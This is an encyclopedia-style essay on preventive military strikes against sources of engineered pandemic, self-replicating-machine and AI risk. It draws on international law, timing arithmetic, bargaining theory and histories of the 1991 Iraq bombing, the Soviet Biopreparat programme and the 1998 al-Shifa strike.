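# Preventive military strikes on sources of engineered biological and technological risk

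## What a preventive strike is and how fast it must be

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a danger that may arise later, when no attack by the other side is imminent. States have carried out such strikes against nuclear reactors and suspected weapons plants. Some strategists and writers on catastrophic risk now ask whether they could also work against newer dangers, namely engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that their makers can no longer control. Each of these would begin at a source site, the laboratory, factory or data centre where people are making it, and then grow. Bombing the site might end the danger if done early enough, but a late strike would be an act of war that achieved little.

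### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an influential reason for taking such dangers seriously. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

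Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

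Two of Bostrom's thought experiments help show that military strikes could be useful, if at all, only against dangerous work that needs a particular place and takes time. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. No list of targets could be complete, because any kitchen could be a source site. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to make an agent that can kill billions in a single release. Because the team must work somewhere during that year, someone could in principle find it.

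Bostrom's own remedy is preventive policing, in which a state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. In the extreme version, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software passes suspicious scenes to human officers. Bostrom estimates that this system would cost about US$140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Unlike bombing another country's laboratory, which Bostrom does not propose, this policing takes place within a state's own borders.

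Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis connects to preventive strikes through the case of a state that refuses to police itself. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other states would have good grounds to complain. He also concedes that, as far as the hypothesis alone goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a stabilising scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Someone who accepts both points, and doubts that the world will build the necessary institutions in time, is close to considering air strikes.

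Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is now. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between the two and leaves the question open. Nielsen also remarks that whether a simple recipe for catastrophe exists depends on accidental facts about the world as well as on the laws of physics. For example, whether a given molecule sets off a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. So a government considering a strike might know exactly what a laboratory was making and still not know how dangerous it was.

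### Preventive and preemptive attack in law

A preemptive strike is an attack by a side that believes the other is about to attack. People often use "preemptive" and "preventive" as synonyms, but much of the law on the subject depends on the difference.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from threatening or using force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Many lawyers also apply an older rule from customary law. In December 1837 Canadian militiamen crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Upper Canada. The dispute that followed led to the Caroline test, which allows a state to strike first only if the need is "instant, overwhelming", no other means will work and there is no time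 to deliberate.

Lawyers still dispute how the Charter and the custom fit together. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose analysis of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran appeared in Middle East Eye, distinguishes three positions. The broadest allows a state to strike preventively, which Milanovic considers unlawful under the Charter. The narrowest requires a state to wait until an attack has happened. The middle position permits force against an imminent attack. Some lawyers take "imminent" to mean that the attack is about to happen. Others take it to mean that the attacker has both the intent and the capability to attack, and the defender has its last chance to deflect the attack.

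A UN high-level panel took the middle position in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent threat if no other means would deflect it and the response was proportionate. It said a state with good arguments and evidence for acting against a more distant threat should take them to the Security Council, which can authorise force at any time. The panel's reason was the precedent that acting without the Council would set: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." The United States had taken the other side in its National Security Strategy, promising to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The American Society of International Law's *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel* treats the panel's answer as a clear rejection of that doctrine. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution replied that a threat's gravity and probability matter more to any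 responsible policymaker than its imminence.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 revived the argument. According to Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, American officials justified the attack as anticipatory self-defence against a nuclear programme, a doctrine that the Charter "has never accommodated". Secretary of State Marco Rubio also called the threat imminent, arguing that Israel was about to strike and Iran would respond by hitting American forces. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) objects that a state cannot preempt the reply to an attack it has helped to plan. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the operations and discusses anticipatory self-defence.

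Engineered risks fit badly into this scheme. The panel reasoned that if the Council declines to authorise force against a non-imminent threat, "there will be, by definition, time to pursue other strategies". That is a fair inference about a weapons programme that needs years, but not about something that doubles every day, when there may be no attack in prospect and only a week left to act. A laboratory leak is harder still to fit, because there is no attacker. A foreign government facing one might be at its last window of opportunity, but it could not show hostile intent, and an accident is hard to describe as an armed attack on any of Milanovic's three readings.

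The Security Council could still act, since the panel read the Council's powers as covering omissions as well as acts, and potential threats as well as actual ones. But any permanent member can veto action, and some of them own the most likely source sites. Khachatryan recounts that after the February 2026 strikes, the Council passed a resolution that demanded an end to Iran's attacks on its neighbours but did not mention the strikes that had started the war.

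### From the first sign to the impact

A government must complete five steps to carry out a preventive strike. It must detect unusual activity, identify what it is, establish who or what site the danger came from (attribution), decide whether to strike, and get the weapons to the target. Identification is often hard because the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses.

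Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, points out that a missile more or less reveals its launch point, whereas some biological and cyber attacks could be very difficult to trace, and an attacker may plant evidence against someone else. A strike based on a false attribution would hit the wrong country.

The time from the first sign to the moment weapons hit the source, including analysis and decision, is the detection-to-strike time. Call it L. Suppose that observers first notice the threat when its size is N<sub>d</sub>, whether that counts infections, machines or copies of a program, and that it doubles in every period of length D. After a delay of L it has reached

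N = N<sub>d</sub> × 2^(L/D)

If N<sub>max</sub> is the largest size at which a strike would still work, then N must not exceed N<sub>max</sub>. Dividing both sides by N<sub>d</sub>, taking logarithms to base 2 and multiplying by D gives the time available:

L ≤ D × log<sub>2</sub>(N<sub>max</sub>/N<sub>d</sub>)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. Suppose a threat doubles daily, observers notice it at a size of 100, and it becomes unmanageable at 10,000. Growing a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, so the government has about 6.6 days. If identification takes two days, attribution three and deliberation one, about 15 hours remain for the strike.

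The next table gives the days available for the same limit of 10,000 under other assumptions.

| Doubling time | Noticed at 1,000 | Noticed at 100 | Noticed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6.6 | 13.3 | 19.9 |
| 1 day | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 12 hours | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 6 hours | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Halving the doubling time halves the time allowed, because the same number of doublings remain and each takes half as long. Governments do not deliberate twice as fast to compensate. If the threat in the example doubled every twelve hours and the government still took 6.6 days, the threat would reach about a million by the time the weapons arrived, a hundred times the limit. A modest underestimate of the growth rate also makes leaders think they have more time than they do. If they believe the doubling time is a day when it is really 19 hours, they have about 5.3 days, not 6.6.

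Better detection adds only limited time to act. Detecting a threat at a tenth of the size at which it would otherwise be noticed adds 3.3 doublings of warning, however fast it grows. That is more than three days for a threat that doubles daily, but only about twenty hours for one that doubles every six hours.

All this holds only while the growth rate stays constant and the whole threat is at the site. Growth slows when a threat runs short of hosts, materials or chips, so the formula overestimates its later size. The second condition matters far more. If a strike destroys the site when the threat has reached 10,000, but 100 have already left, it eliminates 99 per cent of the threat. The remaining 100, still doubling daily, are back at 10,000 in 6.6 days. In general, if a fraction r survives elsewhere, the strike delays the threat by log<sub>2</sub>(1/r) doubling times. Even a single survivor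 out of 10,000 would restore the original number in about thirteen days.

The deadline is therefore the first departure from the site. This may come before anyone has noticed anything, in which case no value of L is short enough. A later strike could still help by gaining time for vaccines, quarantine or shutdowns, but it would no longer end the danger.

### Strategic stability

Speed also makes such a strike risky when the site is in a nuclear-armed state. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have no strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Chyba divides it into crisis stability and arms race stability. Under crisis stability, each state expects devastating retaliation and so does not deliberately escalate to nuclear use, and false information or a breakdown in command does not lead to escalation by mistake. Under arms race stability, states have reason to avoid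 a cycle of deployment and counter-deployment that would weaken crisis stability.

Stability depends on whether each side can still retaliate after a first strike. Chyba gives the example of a missile that carries several independently aimed warheads. Putting it in a vulnerable silo gives the enemy a reason to strike first, because one or two incoming warheads could destroy many. The enemy has much less reason to do so if the missile is on a submarine that it cannot find.

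A preventive strike on a laboratory or data centre can disturb nuclear deterrence even if it hits no nuclear weapons. The leaders under attack must quickly judge whether the strike is limited or the start of a larger attack. The search for the site may alarm them even earlier. Chyba observes that a state that finds an intruder in its military networks may be unable to tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing a first strike, and a government trying to shorten the time from detection to strike will want that kind of access. Better disease surveillance, by contrast, detects outbreaks earlier without threatening any state's deterrent, and Chyba judges it purely stabilising.

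Chyba notes that the Obama administration gave advanced biological weapons as one important reason for not declaring that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons is to deter other nuclear weapons.

### Why a state might fight now

A rational government might consider a preventive strike, despite the danger, because of the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because fighting destroys value, some bargain always exists that both sides would prefer to war. They may still fight if neither can trust the other to keep the bargain later, which is the commitment problem.

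Fearon's model has a rising state A and a declining state B, which divide a stake worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p<sub>1</sub> today and will be a higher p<sub>2</sub> from the next period on. Both discount the future by a factor δ per period, and war costs B an amount c<sub>B</sub>. Once A has grown stronger it will demand as much as B will tolerate, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise. B does better to attack at once whenever

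δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>

If A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 80 per cent, δ is 0.9, and war costs B one period's stake, then attacking now is worth 0.7/0.1 − 1 = 6 to B. Waiting gives B at most the entire stake today and a tenth of it in every later period, which is worth 1.9, so B attacks. If A's chance rose only to 34 per cent, B would narrowly prefer peace.

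Fearon stresses that B, the declining state, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. It need not expect an invasion. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power. Fearon argues that the preventive motive probably did not produce that war alone, but that it made Berlin much more willing to run the risk. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind preventive war and preemptive attack, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Powell adds that a state may also attack because deterring a threat forever could cost more than trying once to eliminate it.

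The theory also suggests that a rising state could avoid a preventive strike by limiting its own future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, observes that states often do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. A rival must be able to see that the limit is real, though. Chyba doubts that this is possible for AI or biotechnology, because government advances in AI may stay invisible without espionage and commercial incentives in biotechnology are so strong that formal arms control "seems fanciful".

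The commitment problem does not apply equally to every engineered danger. A race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would shift power between states, and the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to that race. An escaped pathogen does not shift power in any state's favour. The government of the country where it escapes has strong reasons to contain it and can usually reach the building sooner than a foreign air force can. For that kind of danger, a foreign strike makes most sense where the host government cannot act, refuses to act, or does not believe the warning.

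### Four questions for every case

The United Nations panel wanted the Security Council to ask, before authorising force, whether military action had a reasonable chance of success and whether its consequences were likely to be worse than those of inaction. For a strike on a source site, that test can be divided into four questions.

A preventive strike raises four questions. Could anyone find the danger and tell it apart from legitimate work? Could weapons reach it in time, given how fast it grows and how long governments take to be sure of the threat? Would destroying the site end the danger, or would copies, people and knowledge survive elsewhere? How would the attacked state and the other nuclear powers react?

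## Hidden biological weapons plants in Iraq and the Soviet Union

The attempt to destroy Iraq's biological weapons from the air is the best documented of its kind, because United Nations inspectors later spent years on the ground checking what the bombs had hit. In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began the air campaign that preceded the recovery of Kuwait, and its targets included Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological sites. These attacks were part of a war, so they were not strictly preventive strikes. But the coalition had months to prepare and almost unchallenged control of the sky, so Iraq shows how well an air force can find and destroy such weapons under favorable conditions.

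### What the coalition knew and what it bombed

Before the war, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had the most extensive biological weapons programme in the Middle East. According to the CIA's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure* (2000), they were confident that Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. They also assumed, without reliable reports, that Iraq had put both into weapons. Both judgments were correct, but the agencies did not know that Iraq had also put a third agent, the fungal poison aflatoxin, into weapons.

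According to the Department of Defense's *Biological Warfare Investigation* (2001), a military medical board recommended vaccinating troops against anthrax and botulism in August 1990. The American commander in the Gulf later ordered a vaccination programme. Commanders could vaccinate soldiers knowing only which agents Iraq had, but to bomb those agents they needed to know which buildings held them, and the agencies knew much less about that.

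Coalition aircraft badly damaged the best-known site, Salman Pak, a research centre about 30 km south-east of Baghdad. They also flattened Muthanna, the chemical weapons complex where Iraq had restarted its biological work in 1985. Muthanna was easy to recognise by its air defences, gun towers and three perimeter fences, according to the Middle East Policy Council. But the biological team had moved out in 1987. Iraq used Muthanna again in December 1990 to fill bombs and missile warheads, then moved them elsewhere before the air campaign began.

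The most wasteful mistake concerned refrigerated bunkers. Iraq had built four reinforced bunkers beside Salman Pak, behind a triple fence, and two of them had cooling units by the start of the war. Analysts thought these two might hold biological agents because they were next to a biological laboratory. They then identified 19 more climate-controlled bunkers of the same design in ammunition depots around Baghdad, though they had no other evidence linking those to biological weapons. Coalition aircraft destroyed eight of the 21 cooled bunkers and severely damaged 11, and analysts located the last two too late for an attack. UN inspectors later visited some of the bunkers and found no sign of biological weapons, and the CIA concluded that the bunkers had held none when they were bombed. Cooled bunkers suit many heat-sensitive munitions, and these had far more room than Iraq's biological weapons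 needed.

Iraq had buried some of its filled weapons in open ground at three places and put the rest in an abandoned railway tunnel. Bombs appear to have hit none of them, though the CIA could not entirely rule out a hit at an airbase in western Iraq, where bombing had damaged weapons of a type that Iraq used for both chemical and biological agents.

During the war, damage assessments counted 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed, according to the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of the US Congress. The figure covered only sites on the planners' list. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a summary by the last UN inspection body in Iraq, reports that the coalition had targeted only one of the programme's five main sites, Salman Pak. According to the CIA, aircraft had bombed five of the nine places where Iraq admitted producing agents, but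 the bombs missed the production areas, which had made nothing for at least six months. UNMOVIC and the CIA differ over how badly the bombing damaged the programme's buildings at Salman Pak, but this matters little because the main production was elsewhere by 1991.

Iraq later declared how much agent each plant had made. In the figures the CIA lists, about 97 per cent of the total volume came from three plants that no aircraft attacked, and nearly three quarters came from one of them, Al Hakam. The total combines agents of very different potency, and the CIA thought true output might have been several times higher than Iraq admitted, but the gap between the attacked and unattacked plants is wide. A Pentagon-sponsored survey of the air war found that precision bombing had not destroyed Iraq's nuclear, chemical or biological programmes, despite wartime claims, according to the Los Angeles Times'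 *Air Power--No Magic Bullet* (1993).

### Al Hakam

Iraq built the Al Hakam plant in the desert 60 km from Baghdad over nine months in 1988. Foreign companies had largely designed and built the complex at Muthanna, and their presence had exposed its purpose. To avoid repeating this, Iraq used no foreign companies or contractors at Al Hakam, had other Iraqi agencies front the purchases, and classified the plant's location and purpose. According to UNMOVIC, this secrecy is why the coalition did not identify the plant before the war or bomb it.

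Foreign governments obstructed Al Hakam without knowing that it existed. When Iraq tried to buy large equipment for it abroad, the suppliers could not obtain export licences, so Iraq had to move machinery from a veterinary laboratory and an animal-feed plant instead. Iraq said it also abandoned one line of research because it could not import what it needed.

After the war the Security Council required Iraq to declare its biological facilities. In May 1991 Iraq declared Al Hakam as a civilian plant, intended for vaccines or for single-cell protein, a feed made from microbes. No intelligence source had identified the plant before then. CIA analysts then grew suspicious, and their September 1991 assessment listed it as a producer of biological agents.

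UN inspectors first visited that month. They noticed air defences around the perimeter, bunker-like buildings set far apart, signs of hurried construction and a business plan that made little sense. But Iraq had already cleaned its sites, removed the records, altered the equipment and prepared cover stories, and the samples came back negative. The inspectors also reasoned that a plant with such weak safeguards against leaks could not be meant for dangerous germs, but Iraq later explained that it had accepted the risk.

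UN inspectors exposed the plant at Al Hakam by comparing the amount of growth medium, the nutrient material used to grow microbes, that Iraq had imported with the amount it could explain. Under that pressure, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk there. The Department of Defense gives most of the credit to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and former weapons chief, who defected to Jordan in August. Because Iraq had already admitted to production at Al Hakam by then, the timing supports the inspectors' claim to have exposed that plant. Kamel's defection led Iraq to admit that it had also used two other civilian sites and had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. In 1996 Iraq demolished all of Al Hakam under UN supervision.

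Inspectors had needed four years to establish what the plant was, even though they could enter it. The delay did little harm because the agents Iraq had put into weapons do not spread from person to person, so no outbreak was growing in the meantime.

### The mobile laboratories that did not exist

In 2003 the United States made the opposite error and alleged weapons plants that did not exist. On 5 February Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons factories on trucks and rail cars, a claim that inspections of fixed sites could not disprove. Much of the story came from an Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence officers had questioned him, and American analysts received his account largely second-hand.

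After the invasion, searchers found two trailers in northern Iraq, and in May American intelligence agencies declared them mobile germ factories. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented his account. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had resumed banned biological work after 1991.

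The memory of Al Hakam probably made the mistake easier, because analysts who had been fooled by one hidden plant had some reason to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. There had been false leads before. In the 1990s governments gave the inspectors a series of tips about suspected biological sites in Iraq, but none of the sites that inspectors visited as a result had belonged to the programme. The tips did not include Al Hakam or the two civilian sites that Iraq later admitted to.

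Biological weapons plants are especially easy to miss, and civilian plants especially easy to mistake for them, because nearly all the equipment is dual-use. UNMOVIC observes that missile and chemical programmes involve some parts and precursors with no innocent purpose, whereas no item of biological production equipment is unambiguously for weapons. Osirak, which Israel bombed in 1981, was recognisably a reactor, but even people inside a plant full of fermenters may disagree about its purpose. There was similar disagreement over al-Shifa, the Sudanese medicine factory that the United States bombed in 1998.

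### What bombs destroyed and what inspectors destroyed

| Part of the programme | Bombing in 1991 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Al Hakam, the main plant | No attack | Iraq demolished it under UN supervision in 1996 |
| Salman Pak, research and pilot production | Heavy damage to buildings | Iraq destroyed the remaining equipment under supervision |
| Two civilian sites near Baghdad | No attack | Iraq destroyed the equipment it had used there, under supervision |
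| Filled bombs and warheads | Probably no damage | Iraq says it destroyed them in 1991; inspectors confirmed 128 of 157 bombs |
| Bulk agent | No damage | Iraq says it destroyed all of it in 1991; inspectors could not confirm the quantities |
| Seed stocks | No known effect | Inspectors could not account for all of them |

Iraq itself, rather than the bombing or the inspectors, destroyed the weapons. It did so secretly in the summer of 1991, after losing the war and accepting the UN Security Council's terms, so the inspectors had to reconstruct events from fragments in the desert.

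The inspectors also made serious mistakes. They visited one of the civilian sites, a vaccine plant, from 1991 to 1995 and judged it legitimate. In October 1991 they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs made for biological agents, which the inspectors thought were chemical munitions. But they could return, ask for invoices and compare answers, whereas an air force that bombs the wrong bunker usually learns nothing about where the right one is.

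The last row of the table matters most for any strike, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a single vial. Iraq declared that it had imported 103 vials of reference strains, and it handed over 90 of them unopened. It had opened the other 13, and UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to account for every culture taken from those, since Iraq could have spread them across the country. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, judged that until March 2003 the country also still had the expertise and equipment for research on biological agents. UNMOVIC wrote that inspections and sanctions may have discouraged Iraq from using them. Bombing alone would have left the expertise in place without inspectors to monitor it.

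### Does an explosion destroy a stock of germs or scatter it?

The CIA concluded that the 1991 bombing released little or no biological agent. This is weak evidence that such bombing is safe, because the bulk stocks were at Al Hakam, which the coalition did not bomb.

Even if the bombs had found their target, they might not have destroyed the agent inside. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) assesses weapons that burrow a few metres into the ground before exploding, and it considers damage to a facility separately from destruction of its contents. A nuclear weapon could crush a store under 100 metres of rock without destroying or releasing any of the agent. Conventional bombs could block the entrances and delay the agent's use. Destroying the agent is harder because enough heat has to reach all of it. Existing conventional penetrators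 could break into shallow bunkers but could not deliver enough energy to destroy a large stock reliably.

A conventional attack would probably release some of the agent. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimated that between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the stock could escape in a form that people could breathe in. At the committee's request, it also modelled releases in the centre of Washington, D.C., and 10 and 50 km to the north-west, assuming that everyone was outdoors, unprotected and standing still.

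| Event modelled | Average deaths, depending on location |
|---|---|
| Release of 1 per cent of a 100-tonne stock of the nerve agent sarin | About 100 to 1,000 |
| 3-kiloton nuclear earth penetrator | 7,000 to 40,000 |
| 30-kiloton nuclear earth penetrator | 30,000 to 130,000 |
| Release of 1 per cent of a 100-kilogram stock of anthrax spores | About 100,000 |

The committee concluded that attacking a chemical store with conventional weapons would most likely kill fewer people than attacking it with nuclear ones, even if some agent escaped, but it could not conclude the same for a biological store. A release of 0.1 kilograms of anthrax spores, the Pentagon's lowest estimate of what would escape from a 100-kilogram stock, would kill about as many people on average as a 3-kiloton nuclear weapon.

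The estimates are rough. The committee called its sarin figures certainly too high and said that wind, shelter and prompt medical care could greatly change the death toll from any release. It put the overall uncertainty of the modelling tools at about a factor of ten. The calculations also assumed that the attacker had found and correctly identified the target, which the National Research Council itself called unrealistic and which was not the case in Iraq. Because anthrax is not contagious, the model could count only the people who breathed in the spores. If the stock were a contagious pathogen, those people would infect others.

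The heat and radiation of a small nuclear weapon can sterilise a stock of agent, but only if the weapon goes off in the chamber where the agent is stored. If it exploded close by, it could release about as much agent as a conventional attack, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* likewise warns that the explosion could send live agent downwind. The weapon would also produce fallout, since no penetrator can go deep enough to contain a nuclear blast. For a hypothetical underground chemical weapons site 60 km from the nearest city, the committee estimated that a 300-kiloton penetrator would kill from about 15,000 to about 800,000 people, depending on wind direction.

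"Agent defeat" weapons are meant to solve this problem without a nuclear explosion, by destroying or neutralising the agent in place instead of blowing it into the air. The National Research Council noted in 2005 that non-nuclear versions were under development and might prove more effective than ordinary bombs. It thought that an existing thermobaric bomb, which produces intense heat, might destroy an agent if it detonated inside the storage chamber. Hitting the chamber, choosing the weapon and estimating how much agent would escape all require knowledge of the building's layout, the containers and where they stand, but in 1991 the coalition did not know that Iraq's main plant existed.

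### Biopreparat

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. It was the only accidental biological release that the National Research Council could use to check its models. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Since 1975 the Soviet Union had been a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons.

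The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme known. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the government created in April 1974 and which employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people in what looked like a civilian network of institutes and factories. The state had been hiding military capacity in civil industry since the 1950s, when it began building microbiological plants that could switch to military production in wartime. By 1988 Biopreparat had 40 facilities in 15 cities. It also controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, so bombing it would have destroyed much of the Soviet medicine supply.

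Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before they knew its scale. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention in January 1984. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, gave the first detailed account after defecting to Britain in October 1989. In 1992 Kanatzhan Alibekov, the organisation's first deputy director, who later called himself Ken Alibek, went to the United States and confirmed that the programme was much larger than outsiders had thought. Biopreparat had by then existed for 18 years, and satellites had not revealed what the two men described.

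Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush took Pasechnik's evidence to Mikhail Gorbachev and pressed for access. Neither the British nor the American government is known to have considered bombing. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, and its leaders would have seen air attacks on dozens of sites across its territory as the start of a general war. A strike would also have come 15 years late, against a programme with thousands of trained scientists, stocks in many places and laboratories near large cities. By 1989 Moscow wanted better relations with the West, which gave diplomats some leverage.

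Diplomacy had mixed results. When American and British inspectors toured four Soviet sites in 1991, they met denials, spotless production tanks and laboratories that staff had stripped of equipment, much as inspectors in Iraq did that year. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed, and that September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on reciprocal visits, but these never reached the Russian military laboratories. The clearest physical success was the dismantling of one of Biopreparat's largest anthrax plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The United States paid for the work after Kazakhstan became independent and invited its help.

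### Which states have such programmes now

In its annual report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) judges that the Soviet programme "was absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia and has continued to evolve. The wording of the report varies with the confidence behind it:

- **Russia and North Korea.** The department assesses that both have offensive programmes and are violating the convention. For Russia it cites the continuing renovation of a military virology institute at Sergiyev Posad, once a Soviet weapons centre, and declarations that it calls incomplete and misleading. It credits North Korea with the ability to engineer organisms genetically.
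- **Iran.** The department assesses that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research and develop biological agents for offensive purposes. It does not know whether the leadership has ordered that the option be kept open, and it finds some permitted research hard to distinguish from prohibited work.
- **China.** It speaks only of concerns about military research on toxins. It assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated it.

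These are the judgements of one government, and Russia, China and Iran reject them. The unclassified text gives little of the evidence, and the convention has no inspectorate to test it. The American record in Iraq also suggests treating such findings with caution. In 1990 the agencies were right that a programme existed but wrong about where most of it was, and in 2003 they were wrong about the programme itself. The 2025 report identifies one Russian institute by name and two Chinese production sites that it dates to before 1972. It names no weapons site in Iran or North Korea, though it says a classified version may contain more.

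## Two medical sites bombed: al-Shifa in 1998 and Iran's Pasteur Institute in 2026

In 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a factory in Khartoum, Sudan, because it believed the factory was helping to make the nerve agent VX. The factory had opened in July 1997, employed more than 300 people and made medicines for people and animals. No proof has emerged since that it made anything else.

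### Thirteen days in August 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda, the Islamist network led by Osama bin Laden, exploded truck bombs at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, killing 224 people. Bin Laden had moved from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996, and American planners looked for targets in both countries.

| August 1998 | Step | Days since the bombings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The national security adviser, Sandy Berger, telephones President Bill Clinton at 5.35 a.m. | 0 |
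| 8 | The White House asks the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff for targets; their first list has twenty | 1 |
| 10 | Clinton's advisers choose cruise missiles over aircraft or troops | 3 |
| 14 | The CIA director, George Tenet, says bin Laden was responsible; Clinton approves an attack | 7 |
| 19 | The advisers settle on al-Shifa, a Sudanese tannery and camps in Afghanistan | 12 |
| 20 | Clinton gives final approval at 3 a.m.; the attack on Khartoum follows about ten and a half hours later | 13 |

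Investigators took a week to be sure who had bombed the embassies. They first suspected Hamas or Hezbollah, then correctly identified bin Laden from intercepted communications, physical evidence and interrogations. The advisers took five more days to settle the targets, and delivering the weapons took less than half a day. The advisers dropped the tannery at the last moment because bombing it might kill civilians without doing bin Laden any harm.

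Al-Shifa was not growing, whereas a threat that doubled daily would have grown about eight-thousandfold in thirteen days. The journalist Christopher Hitchens later asked what the hurry had been. The factory "could not have been folded like a tent", he wrote, and Washington had diplomatic relations with Sudan. He thought Clinton, then in the middle of the Monica Lewinsky scandal, needed to look presidential. The 9/11 Commission, which examined the strike in 2004, found no reason to believe that. Still, the government could have demanded an inspection first and kept its missiles ready.

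The attack also carried a nuclear risk. The missiles bound for Afghanistan had to cross Pakistan, close to a suspected nuclear weapons site, and American officials feared that Pakistan would mistake them for an Indian nuclear attack. They also feared that Pakistani intelligence would warn the Taliban if it learned of the strike too early. General Joseph Ralston therefore told Pakistan's army chief about the missiles in person, ten minutes before they entered Pakistani airspace.

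### The soil sample

The main physical evidence against al-Shifa was a single soil sample that the CIA had secretly obtained months before the strike. It contained EMPTA, a chemical from which VX can be made. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to make small quantities of EMPTA for legitimate purposes, but the American government at first wrongly claimed that the treaty banned it outright.

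Sources disagree about how much EMPTA proves. Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, said that Iraq's was the only weapons programme known to have made VX with it, and that people at the plant had been in contact with Iraqi weapons experts. The organisation that monitors the treaty said that EMPTA had legitimate uses in making fungicides and antibiotics, although no one has documented an industrial use. Michael Barletta, who reviewed the evidence in *The Nonproliferation Review* in 1998, wrote that EMPTA found near the plant's boundary might have been stored or transported nearby rather than made there.

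One positive soil sample can be weak evidence, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose that one in a hundred factories that look as suspicious as al-Shifa makes nerve agent, and that a soil test comes back positive for 90 per cent of those that do and, through contamination, laboratory error or some innocent source, for 5 per cent of the others. A positive result then raises the probability that a factory makes nerve agent from 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A second positive, if its errors were independent of the first, would raise it to about 77 per cent. The officials had other reasons for suspicion, so their starting figure was presumably higher than 1 per cent, but a second sample or a second laboratory would still have been worth waiting for. After the strike, the United States blocked an independent analysis of the sample and opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation.

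Mary McCarthy, who ran intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff, opposed bombing al-Shifa and wrote a formal letter of protest to Clinton. After the attack, analysts at the State Department's intelligence bureau told their chief, Phyllis Oakley, that the CIA's evidence was inadequate. She asked them to check for evidence they had not seen. They found none, and Oakley and her aides agreed that the case against the plant was weak.

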